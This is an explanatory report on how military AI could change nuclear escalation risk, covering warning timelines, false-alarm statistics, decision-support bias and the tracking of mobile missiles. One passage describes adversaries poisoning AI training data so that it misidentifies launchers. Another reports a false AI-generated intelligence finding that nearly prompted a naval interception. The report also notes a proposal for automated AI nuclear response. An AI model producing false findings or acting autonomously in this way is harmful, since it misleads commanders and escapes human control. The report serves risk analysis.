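# How AI Could Change the Paths to Nuclear War, and What States and Experts Need to Know in Common

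## How nuclear crises escalate and where AI enters

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on ballistic missiles at high alert. All nine states are modernising their nuclear forces. They are also investing in artificial intelligence (AI) for military use, including software that identifies objects in satellite images, combines readings from many sensors, forecasts what an opponent may do or drafts text for staff officers.

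Much of specialists' work on AI and nuclear war concerns situations in which people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but AI changes what they believe, how long they have to think, and how safe they think their own weapons are. Specialists also take seriously the more familiar danger, shown in films such as *WarGames*, of a computer that comes close to starting a war by itself.

### Escalation and stability

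An escalation path is a sequence of steps by which a crisis or conventional war could end in the use of nuclear weapons. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI describe the three kinds of escalation usually distinguished in the literature. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, a government losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to make its opponent stop. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without meaning to. This could happen if a state clears a way for its aircraft by bombing a radar that its rival relies on for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a retaliatory launch prompted by a false alarm from a faulty warning system.

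These kinds of escalation can overlap. A leader who wrongly concludes that an attack is coming, and strikes first to blunt it, has escalated both on purpose and by mistake. A bad assessment can contribute to any of the three kinds, and assessments are a large part of what armed forces want from AI.

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains by striking first. Submarines hidden at sea and mobile missile launchers on land provide this capability.

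Counterforce means targeting an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear weapons and their command system. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a counterforce attack has a reason to use them early. Even a conventional missile, if accurate, could destroy a nuclear launcher that the attacker can find, and armed forces already use AI to find targets.

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, bases, missiles or command links between nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missile attacks. Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so an opponent who sees one being readied cannot tell which kind it carries. The United States also has hardened communications satellites certified for nuclear orders, but *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) points out that in practice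 they carry mostly conventional traffic. An enemy might attack them to win a conventional battle and, in doing so, damage the president's means of commanding nuclear forces.

### The chain from sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state warns, orders and controls its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 includes 250 separate systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, say these systems must meet an "always/never" requirement: forces must always be able to carry out a valid order, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one. The two demands conflict because procedures that make a launch quicker and surer tend to make a wrongful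 launch easier too.

In the American case, the chain begins with sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track the missile later in its flight. Warning staff then assess the data. Before telling the President that an attack is under way, they look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, because something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. For example, sunlight reflected into an infrared sensor should produce no radar echo.

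If the warning holds up, officers convene a conference call. Hays describes a graded series of these calls, in which participants first review the data and later deal with the response in a "missile attack conference". The calls link the President with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, which is the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. Participants follow a script to save time and make sure nobody skips a check.

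The President alone then makes the decision. A military aide carries a satchel with prepared war plans, and the President can choose one of them or, if time allows, ask for an alternative. There may not be time, because a long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. According to a companion Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, some analysts estimate that the other steps would leave the President less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

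To order a nuclear strike, the President proves his identity with a code. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. The crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Unlike a bomber, an intercontinental missile cannot be recalled or disabled after launch.

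Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of all nine nuclear-armed states, distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides that ability among several people so that no rogue officer can act alone, but it doesn't protect against a valid order based on a false picture of events. Officers may advise the US President and question whether an order is lawful, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Safeguards against a false picture therefore have to work before the order, in the sensors, the assessment and the conference. Hays considers merging early-warning data a promising use of AI, and argues that clearer data could leave time for a longer conference with more people. The same software could also introduce an error into the data on which every later step depends.

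The 10-minute estimate assumes that the President wants to act before the missiles land. Launch on warning means being ready to launch after sensors detect an attack but before it arrives. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Critics of launch on warning argue that the time pressure could start a war by accident, and that a leader without the option would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. That reply is weaker in a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack and are more likely to read an ambiguous signal as one.

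### How states differ

Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes and hold nearly all the warheads on high alert. France and the United Kingdom have smaller numbers on alert, though SIPRI lists France among the states without a launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers, which would delay any launch. This is changing, at least in China. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may now have up to 34 warheads deployed with operational forces, and it is developing an early-warning system.

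States also differ in their declared policies on first use. China and India say they will not use nuclear weapons first, while Russia and the United States reserve the option, including against some non-nuclear threats. Russia's 2024 doctrine added drones to the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

In the United States, Russia and France, a single leader can order the use of nuclear weapons, while China may require the approval of a collective body. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so the flight time of a missile between them is far shorter than between Russia and the United States.

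A mistaken alert is more dangerous in states that keep missiles ready and let one person decide whether to launch, because someone has to find the mistake within minutes. If warheads are in storage, there are hours or days to find it. Requiring several people to approve a launch gives more people a chance to object, although it helps less if they have all read the same flawed assessment.

### Three places where AI can enter

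States can use AI within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) itself to detect threats, choose targets or advise on whether to use nuclear weapons. They can also use it in the vehicles that deliver the weapons. Russia claimed to have tested Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, in October 2025, and the drone will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Such a weapon raises its own control problem because its operators may have little contact with it after release.

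The last and broadest place AI enters is non-nuclear military systems that shape a crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrate on two groups of these. The first is conventional systems with counterforce potential, such as AI-assisted surveillance that helps locate mobile launchers. The second is decision-support systems, which are software that describes a situation, predicts what may follow or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person.

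Suppose that an image-recognition program labels some trucks as missile launchers. An analyst reports that launchers are leaving their bases, and a briefing presents the report as a sign that the rival is preparing for war. The AI's output has now reached the person who commands the weapons, even though nobody has put AI into the nuclear command system. A rule that keeps AI out of the launch decision would not prevent this. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, centres his warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* on this indirect influence. He fears that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their view of events, and he wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options.

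### Different software, different failures

Nuclear warning systems have used automation from the start. In the 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data, and the missile-warning radars that followed it relied on automatic filtering to separate possible missiles from clutter. Much of this software follows rules that engineers wrote. Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning systems still use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Fixed rules always give the same output for the same input, so engineers can trace an error to its source, but the rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw when writing them.

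Machine learning programs derive patterns from examples that engineers supply, rather than following written rules. Mishra and Reiner describe a tool called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Learned patterns can handle data too varied for written rules. They can also fail without obvious signs when conditions differ from the training examples, and an adversary can exploit this by corrupting the examples or crafting inputs that mislead the program. Users may be unable to explain why an output is wrong.

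The characteristic error of language models, the systems behind chatbots, is a false statement in fluent prose. An officer who would query an odd blip on a radar screen may accept a well-written paragraph. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that such models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models have improved a good deal since, but a lower error rate does not by itself help readers find the remaining errors, and it may make them check less. Different types of software fail in different ways, so evidence about one type is a poor guide to another. For example, a chatbot's behavior in a war game reveals little about the reliability of a program that sorts infrared signals.

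What the software is for matters as much as how it works. Decision-support systems have three functions, and a single product may combine them.

- Descriptive systems organise data into a picture, such as a map of the other side's forces.
- Predictive systems estimate what may happen next.
- Prescriptive systems recommend what to do, for example by ranking possible responses.

A description can influence a leader as strongly as a prescription can, even though prescription looks the most dangerous because it comes closest to the decision. To describe a crisis, someone has to choose what goes at the top of the screen and whether to call a troop movement "routine" or "preparatory".

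Software can forecast where a ballistic missile will land more reliably than whether a government is about to use nuclear weapons. Physics governs a missile's flight, and engineers can check the forecast against tests. A forecast of nuclear use concerns a government's intentions, and there is almost no record to check it against, because no nuclear-armed state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another.

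Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can affect all three functions. Opaque software makes it worse, but even people who understand the software well can show this bias when they have too much data to review or too little time. Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that decision support affects nuclear risk mainly by worsening the conditions under which people exercise judgement, and much less by removing people from the process.

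### Two questions and indirect evidence

The rest of the subject divides into two questions. The first is whether AI opens new escalation paths, makes existing ones shorter or more likely, or in some cases closes them off. There is no known case of AI causing a nuclear crisis, so researchers cannot answer this by counting cases. Much of the other evidence is secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, but they can only assume that it serves mainly in support roles such as maintenance and training. According to Shanahan, no current model or simulation captures the full nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. Researchers therefore rely on strategic theory, the record of past false alarms, experiments on people and on language models, the use of AI in conventional forces, and expert judgement. Each of these sources covers part of an escalation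 path, and researchers have to infer how the parts connect.

The other question is what governments and experts would have to know in common to reduce the danger. A fact is known in common when each side knows it and knows that the others know it too. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They differ on what human control requires, and a rival that cannot see inside another state's command system has to decide during a crisis how far to trust that promise.

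## Theory: decision time, false warnings and misread intentions

Strategic theory examines how a leader with certain beliefs, weapons and time to decide would act. It can show how AI might contribute to nuclear use and what would have to be true at each step, but not how likely the whole sequence is. Some escalation paths depend on how long leaders have to decide, and others on what they believe when they decide.

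### Thirty minutes, step by step

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. In this timeline by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, the president fires land-based missiles before the Russian warheads land. The timeline doesn't consider AI, so the last column below is inferred from what each step involves.

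| Minutes after launch | What happens | Could AI save time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket's hot plume | Hardly: the sensors already transmit instantly |
| 1–4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | Yes, by sorting the sensor data faster |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the President and call advisers | Little: the time goes on reaching people |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat, the options and likely casualties | Some, by preparing the briefing |
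| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and teams confirm the attack | Little: the missiles must first come within view |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates | No: this is the time to protect |
| 17–20 | The President gives an order; the Pentagon checks his identity and transmits it | Some |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals | Some, at the cost of a human check |
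| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos | No |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate | No |

The first assessment and the briefing together take about four minutes. If software did both instantly, the President could start deliberating at about minute 6 instead of minute 10. But the radars would still not confirm the attack until minute 10 at the earliest, so during the extra minutes the President would have evidence only from infrared satellites. The added time would therefore help more with getting advisers on the line than with judging whether the attack is real. According to Blair, some advisers fail to join in time during exercises and real events.

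Less time can be saved after the decision to launch than before it. According to a declassified 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude "about seven minutes" after a presidential decision. Much of that time goes to the missiles' departure and the checks that stop a wrongful launch.

Estimates of how long the President would have to decide differ by about as much time as AI might save. Blair's timeline allows up to seven minutes, while Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. If a submarine fires from near the coast and its warheads arrive in 15 minutes, they land before the President has given an order on Blair's timeline. Blair also expects stealthy cruise missiles to escape detection throughout their flight, in which case faster analysis would not help because there would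 be no sensor data to analyze.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, suggested in a study of presidential decision-making that officials could look for early signs that an adversary is preparing a launch and start drawing up responses then. This would give them more time for discussion once a missile warning arrived. AI could help find such signs, but they are much more ambiguous than a rocket plume, and a government that visibly reacts to them may alarm the other side.

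### Who gets the saved minutes

AI can recognise patterns faster than people. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that using it in early warning could therefore give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. That benefit depends on leaders using the extra time to think.

Faster analysis may not give leaders more time to decide. Suppose that two rivals each need an hour to analyse the other's troop movements and choose a response. One buys software that does the analysis in ten minutes. It could use the other fifty to reconsider. But if it fears that its rival will act first, it has a reason to act at minute ten, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason to buy the same software. Both now have ten minutes, and neither has gained an advantage. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable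 and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) quotes him and warns against significantly speeding up nuclear decisions.

The idea of a race fits a crisis before any launch better than the half-hour after one. In a crisis, each side has less time to decide when the other moves faster. Once missiles are in the air, the time left depends on their flight time, which a rival's faster software doesn't shorten. So an American president could keep the minutes saved in missile warning, provided that procedures reserve them for deliberation. Minutes saved in reading troop movements are easier to lose, because a rival can respond by moving faster.

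Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, doubt that AI will make war much faster. They argue that when machines produce more forecasts, people have to decide which ones matter and what to do about them, and that this work is hard to speed up. They think AI could make conflicts longer and more confused. That would reduce the danger of a very fast war, but a long conventional war between nuclear-armed states is also dangerous because each month brings new chances for a mistake.

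A few writers draw a more radical conclusion from short warning times. In a 2019 article quoted in *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Very few scholars agree. Such a system would have to act on alarms, and most alarms of a nuclear attack are likely to be false.

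### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Three numbers matter: the prior, which is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds; the detection rate, which is how often the system gives an alarm when an attack is real; and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it gives one when there is no attack. Then

chance that an alarm is right = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)].

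Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in any watch period is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack. Over a million periods there would be 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 10 of the 1,010 alarms, or 1%, would be real.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 1 false alarm in 10,000 |
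|---|---|---|
| Quiet period: 1 in 100,000 | Alarm is right about 1% of the time | About 9% |
| Crisis: 1 in 1,000 | About 50% | About 91% |

Even if false alarms were cut tenfold, which would be a great technical achievement, an alarm in a quiet period would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change that. The prior probability of an attack matters most. If a crisis makes an attack a hundred times likelier, an alarm from the original, unimproved equipment goes from almost certainly false to about as likely true as false.

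The prior is a leader's belief about how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. No instrument measures it. Leaders form it from intelligence reports, briefings and the news, all of which AI may now have helped to write. If a mistaken summary persuades a president that the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, he will treat an alarm as 50% likely to be real when the right figure is 1%, and better sensors can't protect him from that mistake.

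The case for using AI in warning systems is that it could reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. Operators can always reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signals, but then they risk missing a real attack. Software that better distinguishes missiles from clutter would reduce both kinds of error. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that both matter for stability because a false alarm may provoke mistaken retaliation, while a warning system that misses attacks makes a first strike more likely to succeed. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles.

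These gains would be worth having, but no program will prevent every false alarm. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual, which the US government released in redacted form and may since have replaced. According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". The manual also sets different standards for different threats. Warnings of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, but short-range missiles in a regional war arrive so quickly that commanders there prefer the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Software that combines both kinds of report would need to show which is which, or a leader could mistake a quick regional report for a carefully checked one.

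The false-alarm rate is also unlikely to stay constant in a crisis. Hayes notes that in peacetime, operators in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile message, which guards against accidental releases. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce this to one. That would remove one protection against mistaken reports at a time when leaders would be more ready to believe an alarm.

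### When two systems make the same mistake

American warning staff look for agreement between infrared satellites and radars because two systems are much less likely to give a false alarm together than one is alone. With the earlier quiet-period figures, if a second system is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both would give a false alarm together only once in a million periods. An alarm from both would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 1% for an alarm from one.

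The 91% figure depends almost entirely on the two systems' errors being independent. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, the figure falls to about 9%. If half do, it falls to about 2%, and the second system makes the warning feel confirmed while adding almost no evidence.

AI could create shared causes of error where there used to be none. Engineers might train the infrared and radar programs on the same incomplete set of simulated attacks, or build both on one supplier's model. A single program might use the infrared track to decide which faint radar echoes to keep, so the radar would seem to confirm the infrared track without being independent of it. Some dependence exists without AI. Hayes points out that the strategic and regional warning systems use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so a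 fault or cyberattack there could affect both.

The same technology could catch shared errors if it were used differently. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings, which may mean the equipment is failing. This software tests the sensor itself, which a second look at the same missile track can't do. In the 1983 false alarm that Messmer recounts, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov drew on knowledge from outside the warning data, including that the system was new and untested. A cross-checking program is most useful if it also has such outside knowledge, and if people still see the satellite and radar assessments separately before anyone combines them.

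### Almost no attacks to learn from

Developers have plenty of examples of rocket launches, including space launches, missile tests and conventional missile attacks, so a program can learn well what a launch looks like. They have no examples of a large nuclear missile attack, so the program has to learn what one looks like from simulations.

Testing has the same gap. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1 attack in 100, an evaluator would have to see it detect about 300 attacks in a row. Engineers can run 300 simulated attacks in an afternoon, but that only tests the system against what the simulation's designers imagined. False alarms are easier to count because quiet days are common, but quiet days reveal little about how often the system would fail in a crisis, when aircraft and missiles are moving in unusual ways and an adversary may be jamming sensors.

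Messmer considers this difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles. She argues that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear crisis, which depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. More capable models can make better use of a few examples and draw on a lot of written history, but no one can use a record of past nuclear attacks to show that these models would be right about the next one.

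### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. They define prediction as using available information to fill in what is missing, and judgement as deciding what is valuable, including how bad each possible mistake would be. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in military logistics, and people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and the goal is disputed, as in strategy and command.

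This division helps to explain why a missile's path is easier to forecast than an opponent's intention. Predicting where a missile will land does not change its course. A government may be hiding its intention, divided over it, or still undecided, and it may change its plans once it learns what the other side is looking for. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to respond to good prediction by changing the problem. If a rival comes to treat mobile launchers leaving their bases as the sign of an attack, a state can move its launchers to frighten that rival, or keep them still while it prepares something else.

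Even with a perfect estimate of the chance that an attack is real, a president deciding whether to launch now or wait has to weigh the harm of each possible mistake. Let W be the harm of waiting when the attack is real, which is the loss of the missiles in their silos. Let F be the harm of launching when the alarm is false, which is a nuclear war that nobody intended. Launching does less expected harm only if the probability of a real attack is greater than F ÷ (F + W). A president who considers an accidental nuclear war 99 times as bad as losing the silos should therefore want to be more than 99% certain before launching. If the alarm is only 50% likely to be real, launching makes sense only if he thinks losing the silos would be worse than an accidental nuclear war.

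Software can estimate the probability, but people have to supply F and W, and they may do so without noticing. An engineer who decides how strong a signal must be before a screen turns red has already weighed missed attacks against false alarms, perhaps years before a president sees the result. An essay published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, objects on similar grounds that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur in military command. This is a fair objection to relying on the distinction as a safeguard, but the distinction is still useful for identifying where somebody has made a value judgement and called it a technical setting.

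### Modelling the other side

Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, opposes giving AI any authority over strikes but wants military planners to use it to anticipate an adversary's response. He imagines a model that combines profiles of Chinese leaders with their objectives, forces and stakes. For a conventional American strike on a naval base on Hainan island, it might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input among several.

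Planners already make such guesses, often without writing them down, and a model's estimate of even a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation might stop a reckless plan. Nobody could check, though, whether the right number was 12%, 2% or 40%. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days they call 70% likely, but no one will observe a hundred strikes on Hainan. Peters writes that if AI can predict such responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The record of nuclear crises is too short to show how well either predicts them, so nobody can establish whether AI is better.

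Leo Keay makes a more modest proposal in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI. He thinks AI should map the routes a crisis might take and shouldn't be judged on whether it predicts the outcome. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games, then runs a scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. In his simulations of American wars with China and Russia, nuclear first use tends to come when a side is about to lose a regional conventional war, well before its survival is at stake.

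Hundreds of runs can find routes that a small group of planners would overlook, but they are poor evidence of how common those routes are. The runs all draw on the same model and much the same source material, so their errors are correlated. Keay reports that human exercises and his own political-military analysis led to similar conclusions, which is encouraging, though less so because the model's source material included insights from war games. A planner can safely use this work as a list of neglected dangers, but the percentages need more caution.

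### Accurate facts and poor decisions

A leader who receives a recommendation without visible reasoning can accept or reject it, but can't easily find where the reasoning is weak. Asking the system to explain itself helps only if the explanation reflects how it reached the answer. Messmer fears that operators would lack both the time and the information to challenge a neural network's mistake. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, add that leaders may defer to fluent systems even on the decision to go to war. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found experimentally that the mere availability of AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know", which may be the most useful answer in a warning conference.

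Slovic and Lin (2026) go further in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if everything it reported were true. Warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than leaders can absorb them. Under that pressure, leaders concentrate on whatever is most vivid, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, and lose sight of consequences that are vast but hard to picture. Psychologists call part of this psychic numbing, the tendency for people's feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims.

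Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, without further American troop deaths. In one group, 31.6% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. When another group was told the strike would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it, a difference of four percentage points.

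The respondents then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike. Slovic and Lin interpret this to mean that the prospect of 2 million deaths made 100,000 look acceptable.

The survey asked members of the public about a hypothetical war, and no AI was involved, so applying its results to a president with AI advisers is an argument by analogy. The result about comparisons is most relevant to decision-support software, which generates and ranks options and so determines which ones appear side by side. Such software could make a nuclear strike look moderate by listing a worse one beside it, even if every statement it displayed were true. The comparison also turned people sharply against the larger strike, which offers some hope. Designers could put the ceasefire and the conventional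 options on the same screen, with the deaths expected from each, and have the program show fewer reports in a crisis.

### Corrupted data and forged evidence

The errors described so far are accidental, but Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that adversaries may also "poison" the data from which a system learns. An enemy who could slip mislabelled images into a training set might teach a program to ignore a certain kind of launcher, or to mistake trucks for launchers. The program would pass ordinary tests if the corruption affected only cases the testers didn't try. A state that discovered such tampering would have to wonder what else it had missed, and in a crisis that doubt could be as harmful as the tampering.

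Forgers don't need access to the other side's systems. A convincing fake video of a leader ordering mobilisation, or a fabricated satellite image, makes an attack seem more likely, so officials are more likely to read the next ambiguous signal as evidence of one. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* treats this kind of degraded information as a separate pathway from the use of AI in launch systems. False content doesn't have to come from an enemy. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report that a false AI-generated intelligence finding about a Chinese ship led US forces to prepare to intercept it.

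AI can also help expose fakes by comparing a suspicious image with other pictures of the same place or checking whether its shadows fit the time of day. But these checks can produce false alarms too. Suppose 1 image in 100 is forged, and a detector catches 95% of forgeries but also flags 5% of genuine images. About five in six flagged images would be genuine, so analysts who discarded everything the detector flagged would lose mostly real evidence, possibly including a picture showing that the other side's launchers had not moved.

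## Theory: fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Accurate intelligence can also make nuclear war more likely. If AI helps one state find another's missile launchers and submarines, the second state has more reason to use them early. Both governments can understand the situation correctly and still become more prepared to strike.

### A model of striking first

A small model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a state suffers 100 units of harm if it is struck first, and 80 if it strikes first, because the enemy still has enough weapons to retaliate. If the state waits and no attack comes, it suffers no harm. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack. The expected harm from waiting is 100 × p, while the harm from striking is 80 whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Striking therefore leads to less expected harm than waiting only if p is above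 80%.

If AI helped the state locate most of the enemy's launchers, a first strike would leave fewer of them to retaliate, and the state's loss from striking first might fall to 30. The threshold would then fall to 30%. A leader who once had to be nearly sure of an enemy attack before striking could now find it worthwhile to strike even when an attack was probably not coming.

The danger grows when both states have this ability and each knows the other's threshold. Suppose state A doesn't know how worried state B is, and guesses that B puts the chance of an attack by A somewhere between 0 and 50%, with every value equally likely. While B's threshold is 80%, nothing in that range would make B strike, so A doesn't need to worry. Once B's threshold is 30%, two-fifths of the range lies above it, so A must put the chance of an attack by B at 40%, which is higher than A's own threshold. A has learned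 nothing new about B's intentions, and B can reason about A in the same way. Thomas Schelling, the Cold War strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

If only one state has the better tracking, the exposed state's threshold stays at 80%, since it still cannot disarm its rival. But it knows that the rival's threshold has fallen, so it may move its launchers out of their bases or prepare to fire on warning. The rival's satellites will detect these steps, which look much like preparations for an attack.

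The model includes only two choices, while real leaders can also negotiate, disperse their forces or fire a single weapon in the hope of stopping a war. It assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting, which is wrong for a state that is losing launchers every day to conventional bombing. It also leaves out moral and political objections to starting a nuclear war, and it assumes that leaders know the costs. Most importantly, the model does not explain how tracking could cut the cost of striking first from 80 to 30, which depends on what the technology can do.

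### Finding mobile missiles

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a missile. To destroy one, an attacker has to see it, recognise it among other vehicles, track it and hit it before it drives away.

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but continuous coverage takes many of them. A 2007 estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office implied that watching a given area 75% of the time in useful detail would take 88 large radar satellites, at about $1 billion each. Companies now build small ones for $5 million to $10 million, but each covers only about a hundredth of the area. Replacing one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones, at a total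 cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

AI helps most with recognition, because no staff of analysts could look at all those images. But according to Fetter and Sankaran, a program that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01% of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million similar vehicles for each launcher, and an attacker who searched only the roads around known missile bases would get fewer false targets for each real one. Fetter and Sankaran also describe an experimental US Air Force program that looked for missiles. When testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles, it was right 25% of the time but reported 90% success.

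That test dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved since. Disguise may be a more lasting obstacle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary freight truck. No software could tell such a vehicle from a real freight truck if the two looked identical in the image.

An attacker can try to get around this by combining readings from different kinds of sensor. A truck that looks ordinary may be identifiable by its radio signals, escort vehicles or the road it came from. AI is well suited to finding such combinations. The owner can respond by using landlines, sending very short radio bursts or setting out hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. Generative AI can also help the owner by making decoy messages hard to tell from authentic ones.

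Even a correct identification goes out of date quickly. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 15 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs to keep watching the launcher while its own missile is in flight.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald modelled the whole chain for radar satellites, including the attack. In his model, tracking launchers took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. He concluded that such satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability.

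Less ambitious surveillance may be more dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state could watch for signs that launchers are about to leave their bases, even if it couldn't follow them afterwards. In a crisis, it would then see a brief chance to strike while the launchers were still parked together, and the state that owned them would know it had that chance.

### Finding submarines

Ballistic missile submarines are harder to find than trucks. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only application that improves detection is using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

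*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better sonar, because submarines have become quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Better processing software can pull a faint signal out of noise, but the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms remains.

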